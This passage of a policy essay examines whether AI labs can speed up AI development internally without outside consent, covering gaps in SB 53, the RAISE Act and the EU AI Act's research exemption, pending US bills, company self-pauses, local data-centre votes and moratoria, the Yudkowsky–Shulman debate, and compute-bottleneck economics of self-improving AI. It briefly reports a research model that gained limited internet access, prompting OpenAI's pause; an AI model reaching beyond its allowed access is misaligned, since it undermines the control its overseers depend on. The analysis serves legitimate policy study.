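It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use, a problem called scope ambiguity. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would have required every advanced AI developer to take part in government evaluations. But it defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not have covered a model kept inside the company.

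Another gap is that the rules tie assessment to fixed moments in a product's life, and internal systems have few such moments. A company might assess a system in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools through February. By March the system could be far more capable with no change disclosed, because the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose and may have judged each one too small. The quarterly summary still arrives, but with training cycles of about three months, that is roughly one summary per generation of models.

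Regulators still can't find out for themselves which systems exist. Customers and journalists soon learn what a released model can do, but outsiders get no such evidence about an internal one. Some of the frameworks let officials demand detailed material, including code and model weights under the 2025 bill, but officials have to know about a system before they can request material on it. The California and New York summaries omit the underlying test results, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

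Some of this has changed since January. The Commission can now enforce the EU's rules, and Illinois's audits will eventually provide an independent check that the California and New York laws lack. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a machine-written summary and so weak evidence, reports that the White House is making incident reports compulsory for all AI companies from October 9, with unclear penalties. These changes all concern reporting or enforcement after the event, so officials may learn more, and sooner, but companies still don't have to wait for their permission.

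### The dispute over research in Europe

The largest gap in the EU's rules may be the exemption for research. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. If using AI to design better AI counts as scientific research or testing, the whole software feedback loop might fall outside the Act.

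Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act's research exemptions do not cover AI that a company uses internally to speed up the development of its commercial models. They read Article 2(6) as covering special-purpose systems, such as models that scientists build to study safety, and regard speeding up commercial work as product development. They also point out that the Act counts supplying a system for a company's "own use" as putting it into service, so internal use would end the testing phase that Article 2(8) protects. Other lawyers disagree. By October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and The Next Web noted that month that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing outside the law.

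Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, offers some support for both the broad and narrow readings of the exemption. It treats a model as being on the market once its maker builds it into a system in service, which would cover most serious internal use. It then excludes a company's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to any product and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties. The narrow reading therefore looks stronger for the most capable models, the ones that matter for takeoff.

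The first real test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Even if Kwon and Casper are right, oversight would be limited. Companies would have to assess the risks of internal systems and report incidents, but regulators would receive mainly a high-level safety framework for those systems, because the detailed model reports are due only when a company puts a model on the market.

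### Bills that would reach development

The most serious attempt to change this is in the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, compares three bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, in effect putting the administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

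The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could require specified levels of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues conclude would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

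A limit on growth would work like a zoning code with a maximum height. Companies could do what they liked below the limit without case-by-case approval, and Congress would have consented in advance to a whole class of research. But a limit on software is harder to check than the height of a building. If CAISI capped chips or electricity, it could measure both, but the software feedback loop improves AI without adding either. If it capped capabilities, it would need tests that keep up with the models and staff who see the results as they come in. This is a strong reason to put evaluators inside the companies, since a quarterly summary would often describe a model that had already been replaced.

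Hashim and colleagues call time the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, or six three-month training cycles. At the recent pace of software progress, a company could by then run about five times as many AI models on the same chips. If AI tripled that pace, as in Todd's example, the company could run about 140 times as many.

The bill may also take effect too late. Even if the new Congress passed it on its first day in January 2027 and the president signed it at once, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. Kwon and Casper note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set March 2028 as the target for what he calls "a true automated AI researcher". OpenAI may well miss that target, but if both schedules held, most of the law would take effect four months after the event it is meant to govern.

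The draft does include a faster tool, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary that could halt a model almost immediately. But the government would have to know what to halt, and in the first 18 months it would mostly have to learn that from the companies, whistleblowers or a visible accident.

None of the three bills is law, and the SAFE draft has one Republican backer. Representative Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said the sponsors were still asking experts for input on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, which makes a strong bill more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. AI companies are also lobbying. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft Anthropic circulated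 to lawmakers would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

Other proposals are blunter. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. This would be a direct form of approval before development. In September, senators had separate plans for a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. An outright ban might also face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have sometimes treated source code as speech.

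An approval rule's design matters as much as its existence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. A deadline limits the consent lag, but it also lets companies release models that an understaffed agency hasn't finished evaluating.

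### Companies that stop themselves

AI companies sometimes halt their own research. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

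The review before staff use is almost exactly the check that the law lacks, but OpenAI runs it and decides the outcome. The pause lasted eleven days, about an eighth of a three-month training cycle. A public body bound by the FDA's 15-day notice rule couldn't have held a hearing in that time on whether training should resume.

A halt that a company starts and ends alone is not democratic consent. Outsiders could not have made OpenAI stop or kept it from restarting. Under the definition of consent lag, the pause doesn't count as a delay, because OpenAI never had to ask anyone. Like Stilz's benevolent monarch, the company kept the power to decide. Its restraint can still be valuable, since a pause for repairs may prevent harm that a public hearing would not.

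A company can make its restraint look more like consent by promising it publicly in advance, so that outsiders know what to expect and can protest if the company breaks the promise. But a company can also withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision when it organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. Such commitments are probably unstable while several companies compete, since a company that stops alone may fall behind the others.

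State law gives such promises some force. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it without the state's approval. It only has to publish material changes within 30 days.

Six companies accepted further commitments from the White House in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan for independent audits and internal controls that leaves the industry regulating itself. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed on dates. By December 31, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and publish a schedule for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, the minimum standards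 for those controls should be in place, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. Auditors also depend on what a company lets them see and publish. When METR, an independent evaluator, assessed Anthropic's pace of research in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In September, a coalition organised around Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits and for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment.

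### Courts, investors and national security

AI companies don't need a permit, but they still have to obey the law. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and hacking is a crime whether or not the hacker has released a product. Executive Order 14409 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The SAFE draft would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, presumably to help victims who might have no remedy under existing law.

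Liability may well make a company more careful about the people it might harm. But courts act after the harm, and they are slow. The books settlement received final approval in July 2026, almost two years after the authors sued, which is enough time for a company to go through about seven training cycles. A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who knows about the injury, and there is none if an internal model merely makes the next model better.

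Investors have a more continuous influence, and securities law makes companies tell them things the public would otherwise not learn. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. But investors usually want growth, and Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune, which would make a long pause very expensive. Shareholders can restrain an AI company, but most people affected by AI own no shares in it.

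National security powers are the best reason to doubt that progress inside an AI lab needs no one's permission. The Commerce Department, without a new statute or a hearing, took Anthropic's models out of public use within days of an order that disclaimed any licensing. The same powers could restrict work inside a company. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even if the employee works in California, so a control on an unreleased model might bar much of a lab's research staff from using it. If the government were frightened enough, it could probably interrupt a software feedback loop much faster than a planning board can reject a data centre.

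Governments can interrupt AI software development, but companies don't have to ask permission first. A builder who needs a permit has to come forward, describe the project and wait, while an AI company can continue until an official learns of something alarming and decides to act. Most of the information officials would need is inside the companies.

Antitrust law can also get in the way of a slowdown. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slowing frontier development in 2026, as LawAI recounts. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued those companies and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said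 safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or clear guidance, rival companies may feel they need the government's permission to slow down together, though each can speed up without it.

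## Does physical construction wait for public consent?

An AI lab can improve its software without applying to anybody, but a company that wants to build a data centre in the United States normally has to apply to several public bodies, and in 2026 voters in many towns turned against such projects. The argument's second premise, that physical expansion needs permission from outsiders, is therefore mostly true of any one site but less true of construction across the whole country. If one town refuses a data centre, another can still accept it, and much building goes ahead under old permissions, under exemptions, or before the permits arrive.

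### Who can refuse

Data centres, gas power plants and chip factories in the United States go through roughly the same stages. The order below is typical, though states differ and developers often work on several stages at once.

| Stage | Data centre | Gas power plant | Chip factory | Can it end the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Land use | Council or county board rezones the land or grants a special permit | Same, though a state siting board can sometimes overrule the town | Same, usually with an eager council | Yes, unless the zoning already allows it |
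| 2. Referendum | Residents petition for a vote on the rezoning, the bonds or a ban | Rare | Rare | Yes, where the vote is binding |
| 3. Proof of need | Usually none | State commission certifies the need, if a regulated utility is building | None | Yes |
| 4. Environmental review | Required in some states, or if federal land, money or permits are involved | Same | Same, often because of federal subsidies | Federal review can only delay; some state reviews can justify a refusal |
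| 5. Air, water and wetland permits | Backup generators, cooling water | Turbines, cooling water | Chemical emissions, wastewater | Yes, but agencies usually approve with conditions |
| 6. Grid connection | Utility studies the new demand | Grid operator studies the new supply | Utility studies the new demand | Mostly delay |
| 7. Lawsuits | Neighbours or campaign groups sue | Same | Same | Courts can delay a project or cancel a permit |

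Federal environmental review can take years but can't end a project by itself, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a project's harms but doesn't require them to prevent those harms. Micron announced a chip factory near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after state and federal reviews. Nobody refused it permission, and the company's own planning probably explains part of the wait.

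Most of the wait for a grid connection is engineering lag and has little to do with consent. Even if public consent were not required, a utility would have to check that its wires and power stations can carry the load.

More bodies can block a power plant than can block a data centre. A gas plant may need a new interstate pipeline, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to approve, and a nuclear plant needs licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When the local grid has no spare capacity, a data centre effectively needs a new power plant's approvals as well as its own.

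### How Americans voted in 2026

Totals for the 2026 votes differ mainly because they were published on different days. On election night, November 3, *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) listed 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading, with about a dozen places yet to report. Once the results were in, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election-tracking site Ballotpedia, put the day's total at 40 of 41. Voters had also decided six measures earlier in the year, all against data centres. Adding those gives the 46 of 47 in Newsweek's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

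That count is already out of date. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The bonds were two measures (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*), so the tally for the year is now 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day pause on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on banning data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more.

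Only some of these votes can stop construction. Of the 40 restrictive results on November 3, Bonatesta lists 17 full or partial bans and three six-month pauses in Maine. In five more, voters refused to open land to data centres, at four sites in Wilmington, Ohio, and one in Boulder City, Nevada. Nine were non-binding. The other six did things like set zoning rules, reject a village's draft terms with a developer, or require financial guarantees. Grove City, Ohio, must now hold a vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, which comes very close to requiring democratic consent for each project.

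Many of the bans apply only to data centres with peak demand above 25 megawatts, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). This exemption for smaller sites hardly matters for a takeoff, since the largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts.

The near-unanimous results probably overstate how hostile the country is. Residents who want to stop a data centre have a much stronger reason to collect signatures than residents who don't mind one, and petitions put 31 of the 38 measures in Ballotpedia's September count on the ballot. The United States has about 19,500 municipalities, and fewer than 50 places voted. Still, the petitioners are not a fringe group. Whalen cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from earlier in the year in which only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their own community.

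The two towns that went the other way voted on narrower questions than whether to allow data centres. Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against a rule that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The mayor, who opposed the rule, also objected to people treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Clarksville's voters decided only how to finance a project that builders had started months earlier.

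### Pauses in cities and in New York

Councils have mostly preferred pauses to bans. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres, usually while officials wrote standards for them. Aton argues that local action is harder for the industry than a state law would be, because companies have to lobby hundreds of local governments and comply with many different rules.

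The pauses vary in length and in how much they stop. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause 7–5 on October 20. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause until June 30, 2027, and won't accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centres before then. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centres on November 10, although no company had applied to build one there.

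On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium on data centres. According to *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the order directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres that can draw at least 50 megawatts. During the pause, which can last up to a year, the Department of Public Service is preparing a general environmental impact statement, open to public comment, that agencies will use to judge later projects.

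New York's order allows more construction than headlines suggested. Developers whose applications were complete by July 14 can continue, and towns can still issue their own permits, although *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press story run by News 12, says that no large data centre can be built in the state during the pause. The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. An AI company might claim that a site used only for training models is a research facility, but Hochul clearly meant the order to cover AI, so officials would probably reject the claim. The Associated Press adds that New York had not been a destination for the largest data centres before the order.

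New York's legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul's office said the bill needed more work, so she acted by order instead. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that the bill was on its way to her desk in early December and that many upstate residents wanted her to sign it. A signed statute would be much better evidence of public consent than an executive order.

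Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states have proposed pauses, mostly without success. Beveridge & Diamond also list a Texas moratorium, dated August 3 and pending a state audit, among other states' proposals.

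### What the refusals leave alone

Most of these measures apply only to future projects. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one in April to restrict data centres, but the measure covers later ones and the city already had a large project (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Harwood's proposed review would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre for which the council had rezoned 320 acres in September 2025. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every incumbent on the city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data centre (Canary Media, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*). That vote does not by itself withdraw the approval.

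A public vote can also stop a project late in planning. In June, Monterey Park, California, passed a ban on data centres with 88% of the vote, and it lasts until voters reverse it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban stopped at least one data centre that was nearly ready for construction, CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports.

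None of the measures on Ballotpedia's November list appears to close a working data centre. A company can usually replace the chips in an existing building with faster ones without going back to the council, as long as it stays within its power supply. The votes also don't cover what a company does with its computers, so they could give the public only limited control over AI software.

Companies can also build in another place. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, predicted that the investment New York turned away would "flow elsewhere". He was speaking for the industry, but he may well be right, since a company can often train AI in any region with enough land, electricity and fibre-optic cable.

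Moving abroad is harder because a company that does so to escape local opposition may still need the US government's approval. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, where no county board could hold a referendum on it, but they still needed American export licences for the chips.

### Yudkowsky and Shulman on bureaucratic time

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to Christiano's case for a slow takeoff by arguing that regulation would block most of AI's economic benefits. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". If so, an AI that designed one in an hour would make vaccines available barely any sooner.

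He extended the point to the rest of the economy. He wrote that governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build houses, but they forbid both, and they would forbid AIs to build houses too. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. So he expected economic growth to stay on trend until an AI became capable enough to act without anyone's approval, at which point requiring permission would no longer protect anybody.

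Carl Shulman rejected what he called the "regulation strangles all big GDP boosts" story in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of their exchange. He went through the American economy sector by sector, using government figures:

- Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law allows robotic factories. They are limited by what robots can do cheaply, as Tesla found when it tried to automate more of its production.
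- Warehouses are lightly regulated, and so are farm machinery and food processing.
- Regulators had been keen to allow self-driving cars once their accident rates matched those of human drivers.
- Restaurants, shops and hotels could mostly use AI to take orders and track stock without new permission.
- Finance, sales and marketing had plenty of room for AI.
- In law and medicine, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve many more clients.
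- Even in construction, companies could profit by doing more efficiently the building that the law already allows.

He thought AI could more than double GDP through activities like these. He also called the internals of software development "almost wholly unregulated", an early statement of the argument's first premise. He observed that new factories go to "friendly jurisdictions" because manufacturers can move.

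Yudkowsky tested this reasoning on the pandemic. He wrote that someone who argued like Shulman in early 2020 would have predicted that some country would let companies build mRNA vaccine factories well before the FDA approved anything, and that the companies would sell doses to a few countries at high prices. Since this had not happened, he thought Shulman's list of opportunities left out the usual disasters. He added that cities could have fenced off roads for cars that drove themselves 99% of the time, but none had.

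Shulman replied that drugs are among the most regulated 10% of the economy, and that vaccine approval had gone much faster than normal. He had correctly bet that it would, though he lost a bet on how well America would control the pandemic. On the disasters, he said that past growth already includes "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", and that AI would still be a much bigger deal after a typical discount for them.

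The vaccine evidence partly supports each of them. Moderna settled on its design in about two days in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccines in December. Before COVID, the fastest vaccine had taken about four years. Most of the eleven months in 2020 went on trials and manufacturing. The companies would have had to do some of this anyway to learn whether the vaccine was safe and effective, so "bureaucratic time" overstates the consent lag.

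Some governments moved ahead of the FDA. China allowed limited use of its own vaccines by July 2020, and Russia approved one in August, before large trials. These countries had looser rules but not the mRNA technology, which stayed with companies that wanted approval from strict regulators. This limits Shulman's point about friendly jurisdictions, because a permissive country only helps if the people who have the technology are willing and allowed to build there.

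Events since 2021 have mostly supported Shulman's view of what the law allows. Waymo now sells rides in driverless taxis in several American cities. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, which suggests that regulators were judging safety and not simply resisting the technology. Shulman also predicted that use of AI chips would keep growing at an enormous rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026).

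Yudkowsky has been right so far about the economy as a whole. American output has not come near doubling, although a quarter of the country's businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. But this isn't strong evidence for his explanation, because companies may be slow to change how they work. The boom in chip sales does not refute him either. Most of the data centres that received those chips got their permits before the votes of 2026, so a wave of refusals would take a while to affect total chip sales.

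### Refusals that lasted

Shulman's examples are mostly industries where the technology was welcome or nobody paid much attention. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht points to nuclear power in America and the Soviet Union, where opponents won. Both countries connected civilian reactors to the grid in the mid-1950s and had strong reasons to want more. But American nuclear growth stalled after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the Soviet government grew wary after Chernobyl. Leicht thinks that the most important energy work in 1955 would have been preparing for the politics, and that AI policy is in a similar position now.

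The refusal lasted. After the accident, American utilities ordered no reactor that they later finished until the two at Vogtle, Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024. But public opposition was only part of the cause, since utilities had been cancelling orders for several years before 1979 as costs rose and electricity demand slowed. France kept building reactors throughout the 1980s. Demand for electricity can also weaken an old refusal. In September 2024 the power company Constellation agreed to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell its electricity to Microsoft, which needs power for data centres.

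Leicht's other case is the American docks. He writes that for about two months in 2024 it looked as though ports might automate, and then the longshoremen's union defeated the idea. The union won even though automation would have made the economy as a whole richer and rival countries had already automated their ports. It struck on the East and Gulf coasts that October, and its current contract, which runs until 2030, prohibits fully automated cargo handling. Some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated years earlier, under a different union's contract.

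A few tens of thousands of dockworkers blocked the change through their contract, and the public had no vote, so the docks are a poor example of public consent. They are better evidence that a small, organised group can hold up automation inside an existing workplace. This matters for robot factories even if no town objects to the building. Leicht expects many more such groups. The white-collar workers whose jobs AI threatens are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers.

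Nuclear power and the docks also suggest that a refusal lasts when companies cannot avoid it by moving elsewhere. A single federal commission licenses every American reactor, and a single labour contract covers ports from Maine to Texas. Data centres, by contrast, face thousands of separate councils, many of which want the tax revenue. Blocking them as thoroughly as reactors would probably take a national rule, such as the moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, or an accident frightening enough to make most towns refuse at once.

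### Building without asking

Elon Musk's company xAI built its first supercomputer in Memphis in 122 days, and NPR reported in September 2024 that the site still lacked environmental permits. The county health department granted an air permit for 15 of its gas turbines in July 2025, after they had been running for months. For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By September 2026 Colossus 2 was the world's largest operating AI data centre, at an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Both sites were already running when the Memphis council passed its 135-day pause that October.

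By building first in Memphis, xAI may have avoided a delay but made voters elsewhere angrier and permission harder for other developers to get. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups had challenged the pollution from xAI's site and the lack of public oversight.

Some developers avoid permits lawfully. E&E News reported on July 8 that dozens of data centres were skipping "time-consuming" permits. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, allowed many of them by right, without case-by-case consent, until March 2025, when its board of supervisors decided to hold hearings and vote on new ones. The change did not remove any of the many already built.

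The federal government has also created exemptions. The Building Chips in America Act, which President Biden signed on October 2, 2024, freed many subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review. On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to find similar exemptions for large data centres and the power equipment that serves them. Neither measure overrides local zoning, so a council could still refuse an exempted project. Congress would have to pass a much more contentious law to take that power away.

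## Can AI software keep improving on the computers already built?

Software might be able to improve for a long time on existing computers, but nobody has tried it, because AI companies have kept adding chips throughout the period researchers have studied. The best estimates put the software feedback loop near the borderline between accelerating by itself and dying out. The argument's third premise, that software improvements alone can greatly advance AI, is therefore plausible but far from established.

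The argument depends most on the premise that AI software can keep improving on existing computers. If software progress requires more chips every few months, it also requires new data centres and the electricity to run them, so a town that rejects a data centre slows the software too. The consent lag would then apply to the software phase, which the argument assumes needs nobody's permission.

### What researchers need the chips for

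AI companies use their research computing power to train the models they intend to use or sell, to run experiments that test new ideas, and to run AI systems that do research themselves. Experiments have used most of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. The computing used by AI systems that do research is now growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

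Sceptics of a software-only takeoff expect experiments to become the bottleneck. AI might soon do the work of a million extra researchers, but most of their ideas would fail, and an AI company could identify the failures only by testing ideas on a fixed number of chips. Optimists reply that a million researchers would design better experiments, try ideas on small models first, and drop the hopeless ones without using any chips.

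### Can thinking replace computing?

Economists would describe this as a disagreement about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages doubled while the price of computing stayed the same, a cost-minimizing lab would use four times as much computing per researcher with an elasticity of 2, and about 1.4 times as much with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0, the amount per researcher would not change, just as a taxi firm needs one driver per car however expensive drivers become.

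The same elasticity, σ, determines what happens when AI makes research labour abundant. In a standard formula, research output is *F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *K* is computing power, *L* is labour, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. A lab starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. AI then multiplies its labour while its computing power stays the same.

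| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 30 | About 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | Just under 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity is 1 or more, extra labour raises output without limit. Below 1, output has a ceiling. In this example, a lab with an elasticity of 0.5 can at most double its output until it gets more chips.

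Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They calculate that if it is below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. They think this is implausible. If it is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and they think the existing evidence leaves an explosion possible.

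Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the data company PitchBook, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and computing prices from the rental rates for AI chips. They measured how much computing per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of computing. This elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can replace computing rather easily.

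Researchers who want to improve the largest models may need to test their ideas on models of nearly the same size, so a lab's useful supply of computing might be the number of such tests it can run. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured computing this way, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

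The results differ because computing became cheaper while the largest models grew. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth and the largest model takes 100 times as much computing to train. A calculation of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but a full-scale test costs ten times as much. AI labs spent a growing share of their budgets on computing over this period. If computing was getting cheaper, they were shifting their spending toward it as its price fell, which suggests that it can replace staff. If tests were getting more expensive, the labs were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

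Both estimates depend on a doubtful assumption about how much computing labs use for experiments. No lab published this figure, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much computing as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the elasticity of 2.58, but a change in the true ratio over time would matter more. For the estimate near zero, the fixed ratio implies that every lab could always run the same number of full-scale tests, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this result "could be badly wrong".

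The elasticity of 2.58 is also questionable, because it fell to about zero when the regression took the size of the largest training runs into account. If it came from the right model, it should not have changed. Neither figure settles the matter, and AI could change the answer. If experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model reliably predicted what would happen at full size, a lab could run a thousand times as many on the same computers. An AI that was better than people at predicting full-size results from small experiments would ease the bottleneck without new chips.

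Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest better ways to find out. A lab could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### When progress feeds on itself

Cunningham and colleagues also work out what a software feedback loop needs to keep accelerating. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers need less computing to train a model to a given ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

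The model has two feedback loops. One, which exists in every field of research, runs from existing efficiency to new improvements, since past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder. The other, which they call the core loop, exists because better algorithms make AI more capable and a more capable AI finds better algorithms. Its strength is the product of two elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing if:

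(elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency) + (elasticity of new improvements to AI capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If a lab's algorithms become twice as efficient, the next month's improvement must also be twice as large to keep percentage growth the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first elasticity is 0.5 and the core loop adds 0.3. Doubling efficiency then makes the monthly improvement only 1.74 times as large, and growth slows by about 13%. If the core loop adds 0.6, the monthly improvement becomes 2.14 times as large, and growth speeds up by about 7%. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that the first elasticity is well below 1, so the core loop has to add enough to bring the total to 1.

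Cunningham and colleagues then rearrange the condition into three quantities that somebody could in principle measure, whose product must exceed 1:

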